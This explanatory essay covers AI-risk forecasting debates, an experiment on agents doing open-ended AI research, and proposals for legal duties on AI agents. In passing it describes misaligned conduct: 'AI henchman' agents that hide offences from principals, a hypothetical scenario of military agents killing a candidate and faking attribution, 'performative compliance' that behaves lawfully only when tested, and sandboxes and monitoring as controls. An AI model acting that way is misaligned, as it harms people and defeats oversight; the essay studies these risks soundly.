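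That answer defends the prediction but makes it a weaker argument about control. If AI does nine tenths of a forecast and a person approves it, "people using AI" have kept up, even though the person may no longer be able to tell a good forecast from a bad one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess a human can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Overseers must be able to notice when something is wrong, and it is unclear how long they will be able to. A sandbox does not need an overseer who understands the task, so the disagreement matters less for hard limits on access than for audits and monitoring that depend on human judgement.

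The two sides also disagree about how to respond to such an uncertain danger. *AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because the true risk might be zero and research could show that it is. The AI Futures Project replies that people who are very unsure whether something is safe should not act as if they were certain it is. It recalls that in early 2020 some commentators dismissed the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic, saying that it required unproven assumptions.

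### What the two camps agree on

Members of both camps then wrote an article together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025). It grew out of a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

The two sides mainly agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed such systems within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress toward strong AGI to depend on slow feedback from the real world, while *AI 2027* expects progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. Its authors' median dates for strong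 AGI were then 2030, 2033 and 2035. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

According to *Common Ground*, both camps also agree on several safeguards. They consider alignment unsolved, and think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They think AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. They also think developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine developers' systems, and whistleblowers need better protection. Neither camp would be surprised if AI still could not book a flight to Paris as reliably as a human travel agent at the end of 2029. A human agent may pick an inconvenient departure, but will not book a flight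 to London and report success.

People who disagree completely about superintelligence can support the same controls on present systems, even if they expect different results from those controls later. *AI 2027* argues that controls other than alignment will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls will keep helping.

### Can AI agents do AI research?

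Much of the case for ordinary safeguards now depends on whether AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had not discussed it much because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the laboratory. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

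By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced a new non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they criticise both those who want to fit the technology around existing institutions and those who think superintelligence will sweep those institutions aside. If AI finds drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, they want to research whether trials could safely be sped up too. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI transforms society. They see alignment as one defence among several, and want resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, to become central.

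They also describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with a checkable answer and what it can do on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The team, which included Narayanan, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not find the answers online or have seen them in training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model that works with tables has drifted from what the model was built to handle.

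Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credits for the model, further credits for computing, and full access to a virtual machine and the web. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the team had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors. Their early ideas also resembled those of the human researchers. They failed at deciding what to do when an idea did not work. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of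 detector it had been looking for could not work. The AI reviewers they consulted pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, and saw most of the same failures. This makes it less likely that a fault in the original set-up caused them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 survey, reports similar difficulties in another test, in which agents matched published results on only a minority of tasks drawn from *Nature* and its sister journals.

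But two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. The experiment is good evidence that mid-2026 agents could do the engineering for a research project but lacked the judgement to complete it, though it is weak evidence about agents a year later.

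Kirgis and colleagues also do not know how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research of this kind. If most improvements come from raising measurable scores, which agents already do well, AI could speed up its own development considerably even if NeurIPS would still reject its papers.

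## The case for legal duties on AI agents themselves

Even if agents remain poor at open-ended research, organisations are already giving them work that employees used to do. Employees have legal duties in that work. A payroll clerk who helps the boss hide income from the tax office may face prosecution, even if the boss ordered it. Software that takes over the payroll has no such duties. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Fordham Law Review*, argues that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves, and that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law. It is probably the fullest statement of this view.

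### What disappears when an agent replaces a person

The article is about the agents that AI companies hope to build, which could do anything a person can do at a computer, with an expert's skill. The article acknowledges that this is too demanding as a legal definition, since an agent that could do most of those tasks would raise most of the same problems. People commit fraud, extortion and many other offences at computers, so these agents would be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them.

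The law currently cannot forbid an AI agent from doing anything, because it directs its commands at people. Even when it regulates a company or a government department, it works through the humans who act for that body. Animals can do harm but cannot break the law, which is why the animal trials of earlier centuries look strange now. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares telling AI to follow the law with telling cows to follow it, since no laws apply to either.

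The authors also draw on agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others. An employee has to obey only an employer's lawful instructions, and one who commits an offence on the employer's orders is still personally liable. These rules assume that whoever carries out an order has duties of their own. That assumption fails when the employer replaces the employee with software.

The article illustrates the gap with a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to save their eyesight. After the prisoner says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of the prisoner and forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacy to stop the medicine. The prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden for violating a constitutional right. Even if the state's immunity prevented the prisoner from suing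 it directly, the state would probably pay the damages, because states usually cover their officials.

Suppose that an AI agent runs the prison and sends the same forged note. The statute allows claims only against a "person", so the prisoner cannot sue the agent. With no liable official, the state has no damages to cover. The medical staff believed the note, so a claim against them would fail too, leaving the prisoner with nobody to sue for the same injury.

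The prisoner example assumes a state with very strong immunity, such as Alabama. The gap is real, but duties on the agent are not the only way to close it. A legislature could also let the prisoner sue the state for what its software does.

### AI henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and treats the law only as a source of risk. It obeys a law if getting caught would harm the principal more than the offence would help. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

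Criminals would find such an agent useful. Unlike a human accomplice, it would not testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and its owner might be able to erase its memory. It could also hide an offence from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. The authors expect some ordinary people to want such agents too. Most would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously hurt someone, but many might not mind if it broke minor rules for them. Every legal limit makes an agent slightly less useful to its buyer, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave them out.

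One of the article's two scenarios is set in 2032. A president is losing a re-election campaign and would do better against the challenger's running mate. Through an AI adviser that can pass orders down the military chain of command, the president secretly orders a team of military hacking agents to assassinate the challenger. The agents learn that the challenger will cross a bridge in a self-driving campaign bus. They take control of the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board, and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who was responsible.

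Human soldiers would have had a duty to refuse that order. O'Keefe and colleagues argue most firmly for legal duties on AI agents used by governments, because anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. AI agents that obey any order would remove that safeguard. Lawsuits are a weak substitute, since immunities protect governments and officials, and an AI agent can't be sent to prison.

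More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies, but few disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

The obvious alternative is to keep agents out of such jobs. In *Common Ground*, the two camps support this for nuclear weapons and government decision-making. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule it out, but they point out that citizens would lose faster and cheaper administration. They also think that officials may need trusted AI systems to check untrusted ones, and that a government may feel forced to adopt agents if its foreign rivals do.

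### Legal actors and the knife

The authors take no position on whether agents should become legal persons, which have rights as well as duties. Their proposal needs only a new category, the "legal actor". An entity is a legal actor if the law treats its actions as its own and imposes duties on it. They argue that rights and duties can exist separately, because the law already protects young children, people in comas and some rivers while expecting little or nothing of them. An AI agent would be the reverse, with duties and possibly no rights.

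Critics object that AI is a tool, and nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues agree about the knife. But if a knife could perceive that somebody was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its own blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. An agent that can read a law, work out that an action would break it and take a different action is like that knife. This argument does not depend on consciousness. (Many offences also require an intention, which the authors think courts could infer from an agent's instructions and behaviour.)

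The knife analogy is a good argument for refusal, but it does not settle who should have the duty. If someone invented a retracting blade, legislators would most likely require manufacturers to fit it, as they do with airbags.

Agents would also need to understand the law well enough to follow it. The article reports that GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time on the LegalBench tests, but recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Models' grades in law school exams rose from no better than a B for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to several A+s for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, according to Lawfare's proceedings. A lack of legal knowledge will probably not be the main obstacle, but a model that can state a law correctly can still break it.

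The category of legal actor has precedents in existing law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites Spain's *entidades sin personalidad jurídica*, or entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and the communities that flat owners form to run their buildings. These entities have their own tax numbers, can hold separate assets and can be sued in their own name. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, work in a similar way. An AI agent could likewise have a pool of money from which to pay fines, and a regulator could withdraw its permission to operate.

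These precedents suggest that courts could handle such a defendant. But funds, like companies, have people behind them who want to avoid fines, and an AI agent with its own pool of money would need such people too.

### Building agents that refuse

Writing a duty into law would not by itself change what an agent does, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders and do not use illegal methods to carry out lawful ones. They draw on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that design, like penalties, can control behaviour. A speed bump, for example, slows cars without the need for fines.

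The law already imposes legal duties on companies and their directors. American states grant company charters only for lawful purposes, a director who deliberately makes a company break the law breaches a duty to the company, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Advocates of such duties for AI agents want something comparable.

Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines mostly required programmers to translate a few legal rules into code. In this one, the agent would read the law in ordinary language, look up changes to it and consult a human lawyer in difficult cases.

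The article leaves much of the enforcement open. A legislature could make the people who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent responsible for ensuring that it follows the law. Courts could let people out of contracts that an AI henchman had tricked them into signing. The authors want every agent used for sensitive government work to pass a test of lawfulness before deployment. They are unsure how much advance regulation private agents need, because a strict approval system could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty.

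### Unwritten rules and company rules

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, gives a broader reason for teaching agents to follow human rules. She argues that people can work together because they share norms and have institutions that settle disputes about those norms, and that AI agents are about to join that system.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares instructions for AI with contracts, which never cover everything. Suppose an employer tells a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract has no rule about vases, because everyone knows that breaking things is unacceptable. A robot that has learned only to move boxes quickly may knock the vase over. Developers cannot list every such obstacle in advance, so the robot needs some access to the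 norms the worker takes for granted.

This covers far more than law, since statutes leave out most of what makes someone a tolerable colleague. It is also a good reason not to rely on obedience to the user, because an agent affects many people who never instructed it. But an agent could learn to respect norms without having any legal duties, so Hadfield's argument supports the proposal's design half more than its legal half.

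AI companies already write rules of conduct for their models. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In the 2023 version, Anthropic asked the model to prefer the response least associated with illegal, fraudulent or manipulative activity. The version discussed in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) also set out Anthropic's reasons for the behaviour it wanted.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version required its models to comply with applicable laws. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. The company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable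 models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

Like laws, these documents limit what a user can get a model to do. But each company writes its own rules without a vote, applies them only to its own models and can change them whenever it likes. If a model seems to break a rule, the company decides whether it did and how to respond, and anyone harmed cannot ask a court to interpret the rule.

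O'Keefe and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer law to values chosen by a company. They cite a controversy from early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 because Google had tried to increase the variety of people in its images. They think developers are too small a group to choose values for everyone. In a democracy, elected legislatures make the laws, people broadly agree on where to find them, and courts settle disputes about what they mean, while ethics has no such procedure.

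O'Keefe introduced the idea in 2022, in a series of posts beginning with *Law-Following AI 1*. In the discussion below that post, O'Keefe bet that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it. A critic later objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway, so the question was whether people would do better to encode what they want from AI directly. The law might add little if developers could reliably give AI good values, but they cannot yet, and people who disagree about values can often still agree that an agent should not commit fraud.

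### Will the training last?

Hernandez Delgado accepts the legal part of the proposal but doubts the technical part. The article gives no technical reason why training a model to follow the law should be easier than training it to follow any other standard. The hard part is making a limit hold when it conflicts with the agent's task or when nobody is watching. In experiments that Hernandez Delgado cites, models sometimes broke explicit prohibitions. An agent might also learn "performative compliance", behaving lawfully only when it detects a test, and so pass the examination that O'Keefe and colleagues want to set before deployment.

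The paper concedes much of this. It says that agents will not follow the law by default, even if their principals want them to, because nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably. It prefers law to other values mainly on grounds of legitimacy. The two sides therefore largely agree about how agents should behave, but it remains an open question whether anyone could certify that agents will behave that way.

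Hernandez Delgado suggests testing agents repeatedly, including after release, and monitoring them in use. The tests should also count how often an agent refuses lawful requests, because an agent could avoid breaking the law by refusing everything. In one encouraging study, researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the laws of war, and most models refused more than 90% of them. But these requests were blatant, and real ones may be better disguised.

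Hernandez Delgado also points out that human legal systems do not assume everyone will obey, and so have ways of detecting and punishing offences. The same caution makes sense for agents. A sandbox or spending limit would have to stop violations that training failed to prevent, and it works the same way whether or not the agent has legal duties.

### Which laws, and how strictly?

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey constitutional law, the core of criminal law and the basic rules on injuring others. They care much less about jaywalking, and do not want agents to obey every law perfectly. Even so, an agent will often face a law whose meaning is unclear.

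An AI agent could rely on its own interpretation of the law, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. The authors prefer that the agent predict what a court would decide. That prediction would have to ignore some things that affect real cases, such as the chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. It would also be little help with the many rules on government power that rarely reach a court.

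Somebody would have to decide whether agents should follow the exact words of a law or its purpose. An agent that follows the words may look for loopholes, as Hernandez Delgado points out. An agent that follows the purpose needs moral and social judgement, which brings back the disagreement over values that relying on law was supposed to avoid. This is a serious problem for the claim that law is a more neutral standard. Human judges have the same difficulty, but they decide one case at a time and other judges can overrule them, whereas a single ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. To reduce that danger, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear disputes about the law for agents.

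Laws also vary by place. An agent that records a phone call with only its user's consent may break the law in California but not in New York. The article is mainly about American law, and Lawfare's proceedings note that tests of legal reasoning often apply to only one jurisdiction. An agent that works across borders would need a rule for choosing between conflicting laws, and the proposal does not yet contain one.

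The authors accept that the law is an incomplete guide to morality, that it sometimes requires people to act immorally, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They do not propose law as the only limit on an agent. But their argument from legitimacy depends on elections and independent courts. In a dictatorship, agents built to the same design could reliably enforce the dictator's decrees.

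Strict obedience can cause trouble even where the laws are good. Participants in the Cambridge workshop noted that people tend to resent perfect enforcement of rules they support, including traffic laws. Legislators sometimes write broad rules because they expect officials to apply them with discretion, and agents that never bent a rule would make those laws harsher than the legislators intended. Refusals could also be unfair. For example, an agent might learn from its training data that men commit more violent crime, and refuse a man's request that it would grant to a woman.

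*A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, argues that such difficulties are a reason not to design a complete system. Because nobody can foresee every complication, it says, legislators and courts should start from agency law and update it as problems appear. O'Keefe and colleagues take a fairly similar approach. They also draw on agency law, and they aim for a "minimally viable" policy that would prevent some of the worst outcomes and leave the rest for later. The approaches differ most over government agents, because if the first disaster is a coup, it may be too late to correct the law afterwards.

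### Duties without rights

Beings with legal duties and no rights have existed before. American slave codes imposed duties on enslaved people and denied them rights. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this history in a footnote and reject the codes as a model for anything. They suggest that this category disappeared with abolition because humans are the only natural beings that can respond to legal reasons, and all humans are entitled to rights.

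The comparison has limits. Slavery was a terrible wrong because enslaved people had lives and interests of their own, and nobody has established that AI systems have any. But the paper leaves open whether future systems might have them, and if they do, a law that gives AI systems only duties would be much harder to defend.

The arrangement may also be unstable. According to the same footnote, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggested that once agents are important in the economy and in social life, people may be strongly tempted to give them rights too. Some proposals already come close to giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado describes a draft scheme by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in which trusted humans would make contracts on an AI system's behalf and promise to pass the benefits on to it. The system would have no enforceable right to those benefits, but they would be rather like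 earnings.

In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) treats this flexibility as an advantage. If the law already recognises agents as legal actors, legislators can more easily give them rights later if there are good reasons to, but they don't have to. People who fear legal rights for machines will find the same point worrying.

### Actual duties or a comparison with humans

A simpler way to hold agents to the law, without giving them duties, is for a court to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe accepts that this test is easy to introduce and close to how people already talk. Someone who complains that a chatbot infringed a copyright probably means something like this.

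O'Keefe's main objection is that agents will increasingly do things no human can. An agent may soon talk to hundreds of people at once, make copies of itself and delegate work to them, or erase its own memory. A jury would struggle to decide whether a human who did these things would have acted reasonably. The comparison with a human also fails for laws that apply only to AI. For example, no human could break a rule requiring agents to announce that they are not human.

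Some scholars want the owner of an agent to pay for the harm it does, as employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. But an employer is liable under that doctrine only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an agent without legal duties cannot commit one. O'Keefe admits that courts could use the comparison with humans here as well, but thinks actual duties would be tidier.

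The point about abilities that humans lack is persuasive for future agents. But most of today's agents use tools made for people and take one step at a time, so the comparison with people still works for them, as O'Keefe more or less grants. The other two points are easier to answer. A legislature can ban companies from deploying agents that hide what they are, and it can make an owner liable for harm an agent causes without first deciding that the agent did wrong.

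*Law-Following AI* itself contains four sample rules, all of which apply to the people who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent. The agent's own duties serve mainly as the standard for judging whether those people met their obligations. A reader could therefore agree that agents must refuse illegal orders and still ask why the duty should belong to the agent, when a person or company would pay the damages.

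## The case for holding only people and companies responsible

In a short essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the legal duties should fall on whoever designed an AI program, trained it, offered it to others or chose to use it. They describe AI programs as technologies that some people use and that affect other people. Unlike people who call AI only code, Ayres and Balkin want courts to judge some cases differently, because current rules could let users of AI escape liability.

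Suppose an investment firm uses an AI agent to manage its clients' pensions. If the agent agrees to buy shares, the firm has to honour the deal even if none of its staff knew about it. If the firm never tested the agent properly, it is liable for carelessness, as it would be for failing to train an employee. The company that hosts the underlying model has a separate duty to make the model reasonably safe for ordinary use.

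Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using a machine in place of a person. Someone who manages other people's savings usually has to meet one of the highest standards of care in law, so a firm that gives the job to an AI agent should have to meet it too. This is probably the most persuasive part of the view, because it requires no theory of what AI is and removes one bad reason for replacing staff with software.

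O'Keefe objects that employers are liable only if the employee has done wrong. This is a problem for treating the agent exactly like an employee, but not for claiming that the firm itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent.

### When nobody meant any harm

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. Suppose a construction company tells an AI agent to win local support for its bid on a city contract. The agent emails forty business owners to say that the mayor took a bribe from a rival firm. The accusation is false, and no employee saw the email before it went out.

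In the United States, a public official who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. If an employee had invented the story, the mayor would have a strong case. But an AI agent wrote this email, nobody at the company knew about it, and AI agents do not have knowledge or intentions in the way people do, so the mayor could lose. Lawyers and philosophers call this kind of problem a responsibility gap and have proposed several ways to close it.

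Ayres and Balkin would use an objective standard, which compares what a defendant did, whatever they were thinking, with what a reasonable person would have done. Courts already judge careless drivers this way. In the mayor's case, a court would ask whether the company took reasonable care when it gave an agent an email account and such a broad goal. It would also ask whether the developer had chosen its training text carefully, filtered and tested the model's output, and kept the safeguards up to date. A warning that the model sometimes makes things up would not excuse a bad design. Where a rule cannot work without an intention, courts could presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

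This standard is stricter than the one for people. An employee who carelessly repeated a false rumour about the mayor, believing it, would not be liable, but a company that was equally careless with its AI agent would be. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that American courts protect careless speakers because people who fear lawsuits may keep quiet even when they have something worthwhile to say. Software does not have this fear, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

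The software's owner may still be deterred from speaking, however. A campaign group that uses an agent to answer voters' letters might switch it off to avoid being sued. Ayres and Balkin consider readers' interests, and respond that courts do not protect malicious lies for readers' sake either. That response does not fully address the interests of people who use an agent to speak for them.

O'Keefe and colleagues understand intention as a disposition to pursue an end, so a court could ask what the agent would have done in different circumstances. If it was trying to ruin the mayor's reputation, it would presumably have reworded the accusation if a filter had blocked it, or found another way to spread it. If it had only misread a news article, it would have dropped the claim after seeing a correction. Engineers who have kept the records and the same version of the model can run the agent again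 with the correction added, which is impossible with a human defendant.

An experiment in *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) suggests what such evidence might look like. An AI agent had to build a small web service with a login while the test environment created obstacles such as missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In fifty runs, the agent kept changing its methods and hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It never replaced its goal with an easier one, even in runs where it gave up. It succeeded most often when all the obstacles appeared at once, apparently because it then had to abandon its first approach and start again.

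Gervais and Nay point out that courts treat this kind of persistence in a person as a sign of purpose. But the agent got its goal from its instructions, so its persistence may be better evidence of what its user wanted than of any purpose of its own. The experiment also needs repeating, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, designed it, ran it and did the initial evaluation of the results with little human guidance.

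Even a clear disposition would settle only part of the mayor's case. Actual malice requires that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. An agent could pursue the contract persistently without anything inside it that corresponds to knowing that the bribe never happened.

Gervais and Nay propose that courts attribute intention to an agent's conduct for one legal purpose at a time. They argue that intention in law has never simply meant what was in someone's mind. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed a paper selling his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously. Companies have no minds either, but courts convict them of crimes by attributing their employees' knowledge to them.

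A court would consider how much the agent decided for itself, whether it kept to its goal despite obstacles, and whether its makers had designed it to win people's trust. It would also consider whether anyone could explain the agent's behaviour and how risky the setting was. In the mayor's case, the company had given the agent a broad aim and let it write in the company's name. A court might therefore treat the email as the company's deliberate statement when awarding damages, but still refuse to convict a manager of a crime.

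However, a company could not easily predict how a court would weigh these factors. One of them would also count towards treating the email as intentional if nobody could explain why the agent wrote it, although a missing explanation is hardly evidence of a purpose. This factor makes more sense as a rule of proof, which Gervais and Nay also suggest. Under that rule, when a company controls a system and cannot reconstruct what it did, a court may assume the version of events least favourable to the company.

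The objective standard is the simplest of these approaches and seems enough to compensate the mayor. The others matter more where the law reserves heavier penalties for deliberate wrongs. American courts, for example, can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement, and an objective standard alone does not establish whether an agent's infringement was wilful.

### Legal persons with nobody inside

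In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Opponents replied that owners would use this status to avoid blame. A company could hand a risky activity to a machine, give the machine very little money and leave anyone it harmed to sue it.

People have used legal persons in this way before. A group of states set up the International Tin Council to control the world tin market. The Council ran up large debts and could not pay them when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states in England and lost, because their contracts were with the Council and not with the states. Courts can look past a legal person to the people who control it, but they do so rarely and unpredictably.

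At least one company has already tried to shift responsibility to its AI. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) describes how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could claim a discount. The airline refused to pay when he claimed it, and later suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument.

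The argument is strongest against full legal personhood, in which the machine has its own assets and its owner is not liable for its debts. It is weaker against O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to make AI agents legal actors, which would also place obligations on the people who develop and use them. A statute could say that an agent's duties never reduce its owner's, but a company's lawyers could still try to shift blame to the agent if it were also a defendant.

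A court would probably also struggle to punish a machine. President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed in 2026 that AI agents should be able to own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. According to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that such an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. A legislature could require the owner to put money in an account for the agent, but the account might be empty by the time anyone won a case. A person who cannot pay damages can still go to prison or apologise, but neither means much for a machine.

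Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, makes a historical argument against legal personhood for AI in a paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She argues that non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years. Examples include the Roman *universitas* (a group that the law treated as one body), companies, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers with legal rights. Courts can find, question, prosecute and replace the officeholders.

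AI agents act in the world without any legal status, and sometimes without a human in the responsible role. Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood by itself would give a court a name to write on the case, but no representative, assets or way to make the agent stop.

This history cannot prove that a legal person without officeholders would never work. Supporters of duties for machines could also accept Rajagopalan's point and require every agent to have a human officeholder. In practice, that rule would be very close to the human-responsibility view.

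### Discipline through software

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, agree that AI agents should not become legal persons, but they rely less on courts. Human agents behave partly because they fear lawsuits and dismissal, and software does not fear either. Desai and Riedl therefore treat the law on human agents as a list of problems and look for ways to prevent them through engineering.

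They mainly emphasize application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed formats programs use to send requests to each other. To buy something, an agent has to send the shop's program a product number, an address and valid card details. The shop's program then sends the card company's program a request to approve the payment. The agent cannot complete the purchase unless both programs accept the requests.

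In one example, an absent-minded historian asks an agent to acquire anything on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent finds a rare book listed at $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been raising their prices in response to each other. (A book about flies did reach about that price on Amazon in 2011.) When the agent tries to buy it, the card company declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit. If the mistake were smaller, the bank could alert the historian, or the historian could dispute the payment afterwards. Shops can also refuse orders from a company whose agents cause too many disputes, which gives that company a strong reason to improve its agents.

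Desai and Riedl criticise Ayres and Balkin for writing as if software could be negligent or have intentions, because they fear this language leads towards legal personhood. They concede that Ayres and Balkin ultimately hold people responsible, so the disagreement about liability is mostly about wording. In practice they differ in emphasis. Ayres and Balkin mainly discuss who should pay after a mistake, while Desai and Riedl want other programs to block the mistake.

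Payments suit this argument well because banks and online shops already have good protections against fraud and error. Even so, an agent that spends $300 too much on a hotel will probably stay within the credit limit, so the limit won't stop it. Email systems don't check whether an accusation is true, so no API would have stopped the message about the mayor.

Desai and Riedl rely mainly on training to make models less likely to write harmful messages. They also want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty, under which a human agent must put the principal's interests first. That would help a user whose agent might otherwise favour a particular shop, but not the mayor, because the false email arguably served the company's interests well.

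### An agent with no owner

The most obvious difficulty for the human-responsibility view is an agent whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a legally accountable person or organisation. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay by Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen, calls such agents "untethered" and contrasts them with the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. In that case, Hugging Face would know whom to sue.

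In *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, a critical response to the essay, Broughel describes some ways this could happen. Thousands of hobbyists already run open-source bots on their own machines. A hobbyist might die or disappear and leave a bot running, or a bot's owner on paper might be a shell company.

Rajagopalan tested five kinds of liability, from negligence to strict liability, in which a defendant pays even without being at fault. All five fail when neither the developer nor the deployer can be identified, because each needs someone to hold responsible. To make sure there is such a person before anything goes wrong, she borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. She proposes registering AI agents, verifying who is behind them, requiring proof that someone can pay for damage, and keeping a way to suspend them.

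Someone who wants to release an agent anonymously is unlikely to register it, so the registration scheme would depend on banks and hosting companies refusing to serve unregistered agents. The law can place duties on those companies. The scheme would do much less about an agent running on a hobbyist's own computer.

Cowen and Pearson ask whether such agents could be governed by making them hold capital. An agent would then have money to lose, which answers part of Harari's objection. But this proposal also departs from the view that only humans should be held responsible, since the agent's own funds would pay for the harm.

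Sometimes an AI agent's owner is known but can't be held liable. In O'Keefe and colleagues' prison example, the state is immune from the prisoner's claim. People who would hold only humans and companies responsible would have to persuade legislators to remove that immunity. This is a serious weakness in their view where governments use agents, because legislators may benefit from keeping the immunity.

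### An owner who cannot pay

A hobbyist whose agent deletes a hospital's records might owe millions but have only a few thousand in the bank, so winning the case would do little for the hospital. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund, so that a victim's payment does not depend on the savings of whoever ran the agent. Compulsory car insurance exists for the same reason.

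Another possibility is to sue the developer, which often has more money than the user. In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis (2026) wants product liability rules to cover the most powerful AI systems, as they do cars, medicines and power tools. Developers argue that these rules, which are state laws, do not apply to their models.

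Product liability would help most when the developer is a large company and the fault lies in the model. It would help less if a hobbyist had downloaded a model's freely available weights, removed the safeguards and connected the model to a hospital's system. The developer might reasonably blame the hobbyist, and the hospital would still need insurance.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

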